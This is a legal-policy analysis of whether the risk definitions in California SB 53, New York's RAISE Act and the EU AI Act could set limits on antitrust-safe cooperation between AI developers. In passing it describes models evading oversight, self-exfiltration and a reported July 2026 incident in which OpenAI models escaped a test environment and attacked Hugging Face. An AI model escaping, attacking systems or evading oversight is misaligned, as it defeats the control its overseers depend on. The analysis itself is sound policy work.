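| Safety document | Safety and security protocol | Frontier AI framework | Safety and security protocol | Frontier AI framework |
| Release banned at unreasonable risk | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Stolen weights reportable without injury | Yes, if the risk of critical harm demonstrably rises | No | Yes, on evidence of increased risk | No |
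| Usual reporting deadline | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Model that reaches 1.03 × 10^26 operations through later training | Probably not covered | Covered | Probably not covered | Covered |
| 400,000 frauds totaling $1.2 billion | Critical harm | Probably not a catastrophic risk | Probably critical harm | Probably not a catastrophic risk |
| Definition of "safety" or "safety research" | None | None | None | None |

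## How the EU AI Act defines systemic risk

The EU AI Act uses the term "systemic risk", which covers much more than mass injury and property damage. The Act's definition has no numerical threshold, whereas California and New York define catastrophic risk by 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, supplies much of the detail that the American legislatures wrote into their statutes. If an antitrust rule borrowed the European term, the term's meaning would depend heavily on whether the rule adopted only the Act's definition or the code's list of risks as well.

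### The wording of Article 3

*Article 3*, point 65 of the EU AI Act defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models" that has a significant impact on the EU market. That impact must come either from the models' reach or from actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The risk must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, which runs from the developer through the companies that build products on its model.

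The Act defines "risk" as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity, and it sets no minimum for either. A remote chance of a pandemic could qualify, and so could milder harm that is widespread and almost certain.

The word "specific" narrows the definition most, and it is hard to apply. Small models can already write convincing scam emails. A frontier model can also choose the victims, hold thousands of conversations at once and collect the money. Lawyers could disagree about whether this is an old risk on a larger scale or a new risk that only the best models pose. The Act's preamble gives some support to the second view. The Future of Life Institute's *Recital 110* describes systemic risks as increasing with a model's capabilities and reach, which suggests that a difference of degree can be enough to make a risk specific.

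The reference to reach is odd because, read literally, it lets a risk qualify as systemic based on how many people use the models, even if nobody's health, safety or rights suffer. The reference to the EU market would cause problems if American law borrowed the definition. An engineered pathogen released anywhere would soon disrupt European trade, but a blackout in Ohio might not.

Point 64 defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models". This standard is relative, and the capabilities need not be dangerous. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) confirm that the standard will move as models improve. A model that can help someone build a weapon today will still be able to do so in three years, when it may be far behind the most advanced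 models. If an antitrust exemption used this definition, two developers could lose their protection for jointly testing a model only because someone else had released a better one.

### How the Act classifies a model

Article 51 classifies a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The Commission can adjust that figure and add benchmarks through secondary legislation.

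Annex XIII lists what the Commission weighs when it designates a model by decision:

- the number of parameters, which include the weights;
- the size or quality of the training data;
- the amount of computing used in training;
- the kinds of input and output the model handles;
- its results on benchmarks and other evaluations, including its autonomy and the tools it can use;
- its reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access;
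- the number of registered end users.

A panel of independent scientists can prompt a designation by sending the Commission an alert. A provider (the Act's word for a company that develops a model and puts it on the market) can ask for a reassessment six months after the designation, but it must give new reasons.

A model can therefore enter the systemic-risk class without anyone showing that it is dangerous. The Act infers the risk from the model's capabilities and then requires the provider to identify it. This makes sense in a law that requires testing, since nobody knows the results before the tests. The classification is less useful for deciding whether two rivals had a good reason to cooperate, because it doesn't depend on what they were studying together.

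A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the compute threshold or learning that it will. Developers allocate computing power in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the main training run. The model described earlier, which passed the American threshold only through later training, used 7 × 10^25 operations in its first stage alone, so its developer would have had to notify the Commission within two weeks of making that estimate. The guidelines treat later training by the same provider as part of the same model's life cycle, and passing 10^26 operations would not change how the Act treats the model.

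If a second company had done the last stage of training, the first company's model would still be covered, but the second company probably wouldn't have a provider's obligations. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, a company that modifies another company's model takes on those obligations only if the modification is significant, and the last stage would have added less than a tenth to the computing used for the original model.

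A provider can try to rebut the presumption when it notifies the Commission. It must present "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that its model, exceptionally, does not pose systemic risks. The most direct way is to show that the model is not among the most advanced, using benchmark results or, if training is unfinished, forecasts of them. The burden is on the provider, and the Commission considers whether the arguments manifestly call the presumption into question and how far the model exceeds the threshold. A provider cannot rebut the presumption by pointing to its safeguards, because in the Commission's view a model with good safeguards still poses risks that somebody has to keep managing. The provider's duties continue while the Commission decides.

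The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. Two developers that built a model purely for safety experiments, and never released it, could reasonably argue that the Act did not apply to it. But the argument might not succeed, because the guidelines define a model's life cycle as starting with its main training run, long before any release.

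### Article 55 and the Code's list of risks

Article 55 gives providers of systemic-risk models four duties. They must evaluate their models, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave); assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level; track, document and report serious incidents; and keep the model and its physical infrastructure adequately secure against cyberattack. The article does not list the risks providers should test for.

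The Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) fills much of that gap. Expert working groups drafted it, with the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio among their chairs. Companies that sign it make ten commitments, and every signatory must treat four risks as systemic:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** the model enables attacks or accidents, for instance by making weapons much easier to design, acquire or use.
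- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offense:** the model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, for instance by finding vulnerabilities automatically.
- **Harmful manipulation:** the model enables someone to distort the beliefs or behavior of large populations or important decision-makers, through persuasion, deception or personalized targeting.

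The first three systemic risks in the Code resemble the ways a model can create catastrophic risk under California's SB 53, but the Code's definition of cyber offense also covers a model that helps a human hacker. Two developers comparing how much their models would help a hacker are therefore clearly working on a systemic risk under the Code.

Signatories must also look for other risks, in three steps. They first list candidates under five headings that follow the statute: public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The Code's examples include major accidents, damage to public mental health, discrimination, loss of privacy, environmental harm, threats to democratic processes, harm to the welfare of animals and other non-humans, and concentration of power. Next, signatories analyze each candidate's nature and possible sources. The Code names 37 such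 sources, including the ability to evade oversight, a tendency to seek power, and weak infrastructure security. Finally, they decide which candidates are systemic. The Code takes three required features from Article 3: the risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, it must significantly affect the EU market, and its impact must be able to spread at scale.

Suppose a provider suspects that millions of lonely users are becoming dependent on its model. The effect on mental health belongs under public health, and the number of users suggests that it can spread. But people also grow attached to much weaker chatbots, so the provider could decide that the risk isn't specific to high-impact capabilities and leave it off its list of systemic risks. A rival with a similar model could reach the opposite conclusion in good faith. The Code tells signatories to settle doubts by consulting the Act's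 definitions of risk and systemic risk, but those definitions are what cause the doubt. Beyond the four specified risks, an antitrust court would therefore have no obvious way to choose between companies that honestly disagree about what a systemic risk is.

### The framework and the model report

Each signatory writes a Safety and Security Framework, similar to California's frontier AI framework. In it, the company explains how it assesses and mitigates systemic risks and when it runs extra tests. It also defines tiers of risk, based mainly on what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than any the model has reached. The company lists the protections it would need for each tier and says when it expects a model to pass the highest tier reached so far.

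The Code sets stricter conditions than SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act for proceeding with a model. A signatory may continue to develop, release or use a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. If they are not, it must first take suitable measures, such as adding safeguards, restricting access or keeping the model off the market. But the company applies its own criteria to its own model, so it can meet this commitment without making any agreement with a rival.

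Before releasing a model, a signatory also sends a model report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these rules. In the report, the company justifies its decision to proceed and gives the results of the relevant evaluations, with at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each. The report also includes any available reports from outside evaluators and the company's plans for developing the model over the following six months. For its most capable models, the company must usually update the report every six months.

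A model report therefore combines safety evidence with commercial plans. The AI Office receives it without redactions, apart from any that national security law requires, and must keep it confidential. The public gets at most a summary, with sensitive commercial information removed. If two developers exchanged their full reports, each would learn the other's product plans for the next half year, and an antitrust enforcer would have good reason to object, even though the Code requires the reports.

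### Cooperation between providers

The Code encourages cooperation, mostly in its preamble. Signatories recognize the advantages of "collaborative efficiency", for example by sharing evaluation methods or infrastructure. They also recognize that cooperation may involve agreements to share information relevant to systemic risk, as long as they protect sensitive information and comply with EU law. That law includes Article 101, which prohibits anticompetitive agreements.

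The passage about agreements is of limited help to rivals. It refers to "such cooperation", and the sentence before it concerns licensees, companies that modify or build on a model, academics and civil society. The phrase may also cover the sharing of methods between rivals, mentioned one sentence earlier, but a cautious lawyer would not rely on that reading. A later sentence mentions collaboration between providers of systemic-risk models, but only as something that signatories should foster by cooperating with the AI Office. None of the ten commitments requires a provider to share anything with a competitor.

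Other parts of the Code still give signatories reasons to talk to each other. They must take account of incidents and near misses involving "similar models", which can include a rival's models, and this is hard to do if nobody discloses them. They must also use independent outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one already judged safe or they cannot find anyone qualified. These evaluators must have no financial, operational or managerial dependence on the signatory. A rival developer could meet this requirement, although the AI Office might doubt the independence of two companies that test each other's models as part of one deal.

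The riskiest invitation lets a signatory use "aggregate forecasts, surveys, and other estimates produced with other providers" when it estimates how soon it will reach the next tier of risk. Only a few companies could plausibly be the first to build a model with some dangerous ability, so a detailed survey about when the industry will build one could easily reveal what each company is planning, even if the survey is anonymous.

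### Serious incidents

Article 55 requires providers of systemic-risk models to report serious incidents, but the Act's definition comes from its rules for AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Under Article 3(49), a serious incident is an incident or malfunction "of an AI system" that directly or indirectly leads to one of four results:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
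- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

This definition is poorly suited to general-purpose models. Such a model is usually one component of an AI system, and another company may have built the rest. If a hospital's diagnostic tool injures a patient, the hospital's supplier will probably know long before the developer of the underlying model. The definition also requires actual harm. If a thief copies a model's weights, or a model copies itself to an outside server, the danger may be enormous before any of the four results occurs. And the definition sets no minimum scale, so a single death counts, even though these providers' other duties concern risks that can spread across a whole market.

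The European Commission tries to fix this in its guidelines. The AI Office reads "serious incident" to include incidents and malfunctions of a general-purpose model, not only of a system, that lead to any of the four results. It also reads the duty to report as covering serious cybersecurity breaches involving the model or its infrastructure, including theft of the weights and the model's own escape, on the grounds that such breaches could affect a provider's other duties to mitigate systemic risk and maintain cybersecurity.

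The result is sensible, but its legal basis is thin. Article 3(49) does not mention cybersecurity breaches, and the guidelines do not claim that a breach satisfies the definition. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative interpretation. A separate draft on serious incidents was published on September 26, 2025 (DLA Piper, 2025). Mondaq's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* notes that the draft leaves out general-purpose models with systemic risk, so it does not help here.

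The Code largely settles the matter for signatories by setting a deadline for each kind of event. The period starts when the signatory learns that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the event is enough to start it.

| Event | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft or escape of model weights | 5 days |
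| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

A signatory whose model weights were stolen but not yet used would have five days to report the theft. In California, the theft alone would not be a critical safety incident. The Code also defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. Signatories do not have to report near misses separately, but a report on a serious incident should include any pattern of related near misses.

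An antitrust exemption for developers sharing information about "serious incidents", as defined in Article 3(49), would adopt the statutory wording without the guidelines or the Code. It would protect a discussion of one injured patient but not of stolen model weights, which rivals probably have more need to discuss.

### Fundamental rights and society as a whole

SB 53's single-incident condition might exclude the earlier example of a model that defrauds 400,000 people, but Article 3(65) has no such condition. If the victims were in Europe, the risk would fit the Code's description of harmful manipulation quite closely, since the model would be using deception and personalized targeting against a large population. The total loss would be evidence of severity, but no particular figure would decide whether the risk was systemic.

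Other harms fall outside the American definitions no matter how large they are. A model that helped a government identify and silence its critics could damage freedom of expression across a continent without seriously injuring 50 people in a single incident. A model that made hiring less fair could affect millions of people without destroying any property. Either harm could be a systemic risk under the Act if it were specific to the most advanced models, because the Act protects fundamental rights as well as health and safety.

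This breadth is a strength in a law that tells each provider to examine its own model, because a provider that looks into a minor risk loses only some time. It would be more dangerous in a rule that allowed competitors to act together. "Society as a whole" could cover an agreement to release models slowly to protect jobs, or to refuse certain kinds of political work, and the companies would be making those choices for everyone. An agreement between the leading developers might well increase concentration of power, which the Code lists among its examples of risk. The four specified risks would be a safer starting point for such a rule, although manipulation is much vaguer than the other three.

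### The position in late 2026

Providers have had these duties since August 2, 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026. It can demand information, evaluate models itself, require a provider to mitigate risks or recall a model, and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

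The EU amended the Act in 2026 but left its provisions on systemic risk mostly unchanged. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), dated July 8, postpones many rules for high-risk AI systems. It does not change the definitions of systemic risk, high-impact capabilities or serious incident, or amend Article 51, Article 55 or Annex XIII. The amendments were in force by July 27, the date of the consolidated text quoted in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*.

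One amendment in the omnibus does affect the Code. It removes the Commission's power to approve a code of practice by a formal act, which would have given the code general validity throughout the EU. According to the omnibus's preamble, codes have limited legal effect and do not create a presumption that a company complies with the Act. The list of four specified risks therefore remains a voluntary reading of Article 3(65), and legislators elsewhere who wanted to use the list in a statute would have to copy it or refer to the Code by name.

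Signing the Code still has practical advantages. The Commission focuses on whether signatories follow the Code, and it may count their commitments in their favor when it sets a fine. Companies that do not sign must show compliance in other ways and can expect more requests for information. By August 2025, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI had signed the whole Code. xAI, now part of SpaceX, had signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta had refused to sign. Article 55 still requires Meta to manage systemic risk, but Meta has not accepted the Code's list of systemic risks, so Meta and OpenAI could not assume in a joint project that they meant the same thing by the term.

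## The case for using these definitions to mark lawful joint work

California applies one definition of catastrophic risk to every frontier developer, and New York will apply a nearly identical one from January 2027, even though Meta and OpenAI may mean different things by "systemic risk". An antitrust rule could use that definition to specify which dangers rivals may work on together. The definition suits this purpose because legislatures chose its terms, large developers already write documents based on them, few cartel agreements would fall within them, and American and European requirements for developers are increasingly similar.

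No prominent proposal appears to borrow these exact terms, so the case has to be assembled from people who want something close. Felstead, who would let developers pause together under an amended NCRPA, would limit that exception to "specific, narrowly-defined safety triggers", but he does not take the triggers from any statute. He also supports a draft bill from the Law Reform Institute that would exempt exchanges of information or assistance about a "frontier model risk" if their purpose is to prevent, investigate or mitigate it. A great deal would depend on what "frontier model risk" meant, and catastrophic risk is an obvious candidate. Abbott (2026), in *Joint Public Inquiry on Potential Additional Guidance Regarding Collaboration Among Competitors*, asked the antitrust agencies for a safe harbor for standards work directed at "objective technical and safety goals". (He was the FTC's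 general counsel from 2018 to 2021.)

The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market research group, devoted its whole comment in the same inquiry to AI. It wants a safe harbor for both AI security (whether someone can compromise a system) and AI safety (whether the system behaves as intended). The two can overlap, since an attacker who poisons a model's training data can make the model behave unsafely. The institute argues that the agencies' 2014 policy statement on sharing cybersecurity information, still in force, suits technical data such as IP addresses but not newer problems such as jailbreaks (inputs that get past a model's safeguards). It also hopes industry-led work will reduce the need for heavier regulation.

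Its safe harbor would be far broader than one based on SB 53, because it would include hallucinations and model drift, a gradual change in how a model performs. But the institute would align the safe harbor with benchmarks from the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and National Institute of Standards and Technology. Its proposal, like the case for borrowing the laws' definitions, therefore rests on the premise that a public body should set the standard.

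### Terms that legislatures chose

The engineers in *Professional Engineers* decided for themselves that competitive bidding endangered the public. A developer seeking protection for work on catastrophic risk would instead have to meet a definition that elected legislators adopted after hearings and amendments.

The business groups that helped to narrow SB 53 were trying to limit a duty. Their lobbying makes the definition safer to use for marking lawful joint work, though it would cover less of that work. If the same definition set both developers' duties and the limits on joint work, a developer that persuaded California to widen it would also widen its own obligations.

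Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* requires California's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer, but not the definition of catastrophic risk. A company that wanted that definition to cover more dangers would have to ask the Legislature to change it. This is good protection against quiet expansion, but it could leave a new danger uncovered for years.

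The argument that legislatures, not companies, wrote these definitions has a limit, because developers still write their own frameworks, including the thresholds at which they think a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. If crossing one of those thresholds permitted a joint pause, the companies would once again be deciding when their own joint conduct is lawful.

### A vocabulary already in use

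Large frontier developers already have to classify their work using these definitions. In California, they must review their frameworks every year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. When they deploy a new frontier model, they must summarize their assessments of its catastrophic risks, and they usually report to the state every three months on the risks of using their models internally. Their lawyers and engineers must therefore agree on whether a worrying test result concerns a catastrophic risk. An antitrust rule with a different definition would make them classify the same result twice.

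The paperwork would also help enforcers. If two developers defended a joint project as work on a catastrophic risk that neither company's framework had ever mentioned, an investigator could start by asking why the frameworks left it out. Developers may redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish, but they must keep the unredacted information for five years.

Some evidence suggests that the common vocabulary is real. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, cites a 2025 study in which Oxford researchers found a great deal of alignment between companies' published frameworks and the EU Code of Practice. CSIS also cites the Future of Life Institute's 2025 index, in which only three of seven companies reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks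 such as bioterrorism, and SaferAI's ratings of companies' risk management, in which the best performer scored 34 percent. Companies can use the same words for very different amounts of work. That may be a reason to let them compare their work, but it also means that a well-written framework is weak evidence of serious safety work.

### Why a cartel would struggle to qualify

An agreement on subscription prices, or on which developer gets to sell to hospitals, has no plausible connection to 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, so developers could not defend it under a catastrophic-risk rule without inventing a danger.

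Hallucinations, by contrast, occur in every chatbot, and customers choose between chatbots partly on how often they make false statements. Under the Competitive Enterprise Institute's broader safe harbor, rivals might present an agreement on how much accuracy to offer as safety work, although they should compete on accuracy. The institute endorses exclusions for bare agreements on price, output, wages or customers, but an agreement on accuracy is not obviously any of these.

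Inventing a danger would carry its own legal risk. California and New York both prohibit materially false or misleading statements about the catastrophic risk from a developer's frontier models, or about its management of that risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. *California SB 53* (AGORA, 2025) allows fines of up to $1 million per violation for a large frontier developer. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* allows a $3 million penalty for a repeat violation. These sums are small beside treble damages, but either state's attorney general would have a reason to investigate the claimed danger.

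The threshold is better at screening out false claims of danger than bad responses to real danger. Suppose three developers each have a model that can give expert-level help with nerve agents. They could share a filter that blocks such requests, or they could all agree to stop selling to chemistry companies for a year. The danger is the same in both cases, but antitrust law exists to prevent agreements like the second, which abandons a class of customers. A rule that borrowed the definition would still have to limit what the developers may do about the danger.

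### Convergence between American and European rules

CSIS compared nine sets of rules as they stood in June 2026: six state bills, the EU Code's Safety and Security chapter, the commitments that 20 AI companies signed at a 2024 summit in Seoul, and a model framework that Anthropic had proposed to legislators. The rules share four duties for developers: to write a safety framework, publish at least a version of it, assess the risks of their models, and mitigate those risks. They differ on which companies and models they cover, which risks count, and how severe a harm must be.

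The think tank attributes the similarities mainly to the same companies, academics and civil society groups advising on texts that developed side by side, and doubts that Europe simply exported its approach. Yoshua Bengio supported SB 1047 before he helped to lead the drafting of the EU Code, and the Stanford researcher Rishi Bommasani worked on both the Code and the expert report that Governor Newsom commissioned. SB 53 then became a benchmark for other states. The law firm Davis Polk reports that Governor Hochul would approve the RAISE Act only with amendments that brought it closer to California's law. A federal discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026 follows the same pattern.

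Both state laws also let a state office accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting rule instead of the state's rule, if the federal rule is substantially equivalent or stricter. When California's Department of Technology reviews the definitions of models and developers, it must align them with federal definitions as far as the purposes of SB 53 allow.

For a developer that sells in both America and Europe, one joint project to assess a danger could therefore help it meet its duties under California, New York and EU law. But CSIS found disagreement over what to govern, which is what a definition of catastrophic risk sets out. Even where the American and European lists overlap, the same term can differ in scope, as it does for cyberattacks that a human directs. Convergence gives a drafter a good reason to borrow the verbs "assess" and "mitigate", but a weaker reason to borrow California's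 whole definition.

### The collective work that SB 53 assumes

Parts of SB 53 make little sense if developers work in isolation. A framework must cover industry-consensus best practices and third-party assessment, and under Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, a large frontier developer that deploys a new model must disclose how far outside evaluators were involved. The Legislature's findings, like New York's, describe frontier AI frameworks as a best practice that the major developers had already established voluntarily.

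A skeptic could answer that none of this requires an agreement between rivals. A university or a specialist testing company can serve as the third party. Developers can also read each other's published frameworks and copy the best ideas, and Felstead notes that courts do not treat such parallel conduct alone as a conspiracy.

The right to redact weakens this answer. A careful company will withhold the exact prompts that got past its safeguards, or the questions it uses to test a model's knowledge of pathogens, because publishing them would help attackers. Yet these details are among the most worth comparing. Companies could reach a consensus on a framework's chapter headings by reading each other's websites, but a consensus on how to run the tests will probably require some private exchange. Abbott sees a similar need for common testing methods, shared procedures for adversarial testing and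 agreed categories for reporting incidents.

### What a safe harbor might say

The Justice Department and the FTC could announce that they will not ordinarily challenge an agreement between AI developers to jointly assess or mitigate a catastrophic risk, as California's Business and Professions Code defines it, if the developers meet five conditions:

- Before they start, they record which danger they are addressing and by which of the listed routes it could cause harm.
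- They exchange only the information that the work reasonably requires, and keep it away from staff who set prices or plan products.
- Each remains free to decide what to develop, when to release it and what to charge.
- They make no agreement about wages or customers, and do not shut out a rival without a technical reason.
- They keep records of the work for five years, as SB 53 requires for redacted information.

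Most of these limits come from Abbott's list of features that should disqualify a collaboration from a safe harbor. He also recommends practical safeguards, such as anonymized data and independent administrators, which would suit exchanges of test results. The rule refers to "AI developers" instead of frontier developers so that a smaller company with a useful safety method could take part. The risk would still have to come from a frontier developer's model.

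Two developers could rely on this safe harbor to run the same pathogen tests on each other's unreleased models and then build a shared filter, but not to promise that neither would release a model until both had passed. After seeing the results, either could still decide alone whether to release its own model. A joint pause would need a separate exception of the kind Felstead proposes.

### Laws that bind one company at a time

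The most serious objection is that SB 53 and the RAISE Act require individual companies to disclose information but do not authorize companies to act together. A developer can comply with every provision of either law without speaking to a rival. Both laws also include a clause under which their duties add to those in other laws, including antitrust law, and relieve nobody of them. A developer that cited SB 53 alone as permission for a joint project would very probably lose, just as citing the Brooks Act did not help the engineers.

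But Congress would grant the exemption, or the agencies a safe harbor, and would take only the wording from California, so the case for borrowing doesn't depend on SB 53 granting permission. Federal drafters often reuse definitions from laws with quite different purposes. For example, the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a bill from Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks, would create an antitrust exemption for work on AI risks. It takes its definition of "artificial intelligence" from a defense authorization act for 2019, and its definitions of "antitrust laws" and "non-Federal entity" from the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act.

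The same bill is also the best evidence against borrowing California's term. Schiff represents California and is unlikely to have overlooked SB 53, yet he and Banks wrote their own definition of an AI security risk, with no minimum for casualties or dollar damage. They may have wanted a federal definition that no state legislature could amend, or thought that a term written for a disclosure duty would work badly in an exemption.

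## The case that these definitions would distort joint work

Schiff and Banks may have had other reasons for writing their own definition, but one borrowed from a frontier AI law could also change which projects rival developers choose to do together. No antitrust rule yet uses "catastrophic risk" or "systemic risk", so any claim about how these terms would affect joint AI work is a prediction. Some predictions are supported by evidence from drug research and European licensing, where companies reshaped their work to fit a legal definition, while others rest mostly on a guess about the behavior of cautious lawyers.

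### Drift toward the listed dangers

Suppose researchers at two developers propose two joint projects. One would test whether their models can guide a novice through making a nerve agent. The other would study why models sometimes give a false account of how they reached an answer, without focusing on any particular disaster. Without a safe harbor, a company lawyer has doubts about both. A safe harbor for work on catastrophic risk might quickly resolve the lawyer's doubts about the nerve-agent project but not about the honesty project. The honesty project would be no less lawful than before, but researchers would soon learn which kind of proposal gets approved. Over several years, joint research could move toward the listed catastrophes and away from basic work that might do more to prevent them.

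Some evidence suggests that lawyers' caution already limits joint work. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* quotes testimony by Chris Meserole, executive director of the Frontier Model Forum, about distillation, which means training a new model on an existing model's outputs. Meserole said that the forum's members had taken "a fairly conservative approach under antitrust law" even when discussing how to identify distillation, and had not discussed how to counter it. The article adds that employees of leading developers, speaking off the record, often cite their in-house lawyers' antitrust worries. Its writers are advocates who drafted an earlier proposal for the Law Reform Institute, which advised the sponsors of the Schiff-Banks bill. Companies may also find antitrust a more respectable excuse than rivalry for not working together. Still, the forum's members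 had strong reasons to discuss distillation.

It is harder to show whether a safe harbor would then shift joint work toward the activities it covers. The closest antitrust precedent is a 1996 EU block exemption for certain patent and know-how licenses, which sorted contract clauses into permitted, doubtful and prohibited lists. It covered only agreements between two parties, so it excluded most technology pools. The European Commission's *Commission Evaluation Report on the Transfer of Technology Block Exemption Regulation* (2001) summarizes what companies, trade associations and law firms thought of the exemption. Critics said that the lists forced companies into a "legal straitjacket" that could discourage the spread of technology or deter more efficient deals. Companies that fitted their agreements to the lists gained useful certainty, but the exemption did little for newer arrangements,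 such as licenses among several parties.

This is roughly what drift would look like, though the evidence is thin. Only about a quarter of the 150 recipients answered the Commission's questionnaire, and the Commission warned that the respondents might not be representative. Companies also have a reason to complain about rules that bind them, and the report does not count the deals they redesigned or abandoned. The EU's separate exemption for joint research has had a better reception, and the Commission cited "overall positive experience" when it replaced it with a new version in 2023. That exemption depends mainly on market shares and a short list of forbidden restrictions. California's definition, which lists three ways a disaster could come about, is closer to the lists that licensing companies disliked.

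A drafter could answer the whole argument by adding one sentence to the law, saying that conduct outside the zone is not presumed unlawful. EU law already takes this position on research agreements, as the National Law Review explained when an earlier version of the research exemption took effect in 2011. The Schiff-Banks bill has no such sentence, but Congress could easily add one. The sentence would stop a plaintiff from arguing that Congress had considered basic research and deliberately left it unprotected.

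It would be less help to the lawyer with the honesty project, who would still have to analyze it from scratch. Europe's rule has not ended the worry either. More than a decade after the rule that the National Law Review described, the European Commission (2022) published a review for universities and public research bodies that still raised the question of how to keep the research exemption from discouraging harmless cooperation. A more direct remedy might be to protect basic safety research whatever danger it concerns, as long as the partners publish their results and promise each other nothing about their products.

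### Smaller developers and efficient models

An antitrust rule that borrowed California's whole definition of catastrophic risk would depend on the threshold of 10^26 training operations, because the definition covers only frontier models. That threshold assumes that more computing produces more capable models, which *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) describes as accurate for the training methods of the preceding several years. The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* says that a definition can easily stop serving its purpose when it uses computing power as a proxy for capability and capability as a proxy for risk. As algorithms improve, a new model below the threshold can be as capable as an older one above it.

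The version of SB 1047 that California's senate passed in May 2024 also covered models trained with less computing power if they could reasonably be expected to perform as well as a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. After critics argued that the bill would stifle innovation, legislators removed this performance test and added the $100 million cost requirement, which could only narrow the set of covered models. SB 53 dropped the cost requirement but did not restore the performance test.

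A gap of this kind in a disclosure law spares a small developer some paperwork, but in an antitrust rule it would deny that developer a protection its largest competitors have. Startups are already at a disadvantage because none belongs to the Frontier Model Forum and legal review takes a larger share of their resources.

A drafter could avoid this problem by borrowing the definition of the risk without the threshold for developers. Even the Labor Code's version would leave out a dangerous model from a small company, so the drafter would have to remove both "frontier developer" and "frontier model" from the definition. This is possible, since the U.S. Senate bill's definition of risk refers simply to "artificial intelligence" and sets no minimum for computing or revenue. But California's term is attractive mainly because large developers already organize their work around it, and each edit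 makes it less like the term they use.

### One term for a duty and a privilege

A company will usually want "catastrophic risk" defined narrowly when the definition determines its duties and broadly when it determines its antitrust protection. Supporters of using the AI-law definition in antitrust expect that a company will be less inclined to push for a broad definition if doing so would also expand its duties.

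But a company can stretch a term's meaning without changing its text. In the earlier example, an unsupervised model defrauds 400,000 people. When the developer decides whether to report the campaign to California, it has a reason to count 400,000 small incidents. If it wants to exchange data on suspicious accounts with a rival under the safe harbor, it has a reason to call the campaign a single incident. Both readings are defensible, and the company would present them to different officials, perhaps years apart.

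Courts might defeat both arguments. California's Legislature asked for a liberal reading of SB 53, but federal courts read antitrust exemptions narrowly. If Congress wrote an exemption in California's words, the developer could have to report the campaign but have no protection for discussing it with a rival.

Amendments are a more serious problem. In 2025, California's legislators removed assistance with cyberattacks from SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. If an antitrust rule had already used that definition, the change would have ended protection for joint tests of how much models help hackers, even though the negotiation had nothing to do with antitrust.

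The next amendment may well widen the definitions instead. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An official from California's Office of Emergency Services told legislators in August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that State Senator Wiener regards the gap as a mistake. If California closed it by widening the definitions, any antitrust rule that referred to them would widen as well. That might be welcome, since developers have good reason to share information about escapes, but nobody would have decided on antitrust grounds to widen the rule.

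The attack also gives some reason to doubt that companies always want narrow duties. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August 2026 it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). According to Fortune (2026), the company wanted the law to require developers to monitor new models during training and evaluation for incidents such as break-ins, and to meet stricter cybersecurity requirements. One request after an embarrassing incident is weak evidence of a change in the industry. California could also add these duties without widening the definition of "catastrophic risk". And a large company may welcome a duty that costs its smaller rivals proportionally more. It is safer to predict that a shared term would give companies more reasons to lobby over it, in directions that are hard to foresee.

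Congress could avoid the problem of amendments by copying California's words instead of citing California's code. But the two definitions would then differ once California amended its own, and developers would have to classify the same work twice, which borrowing the definition was supposed to prevent.

### Commercial work under a safety label

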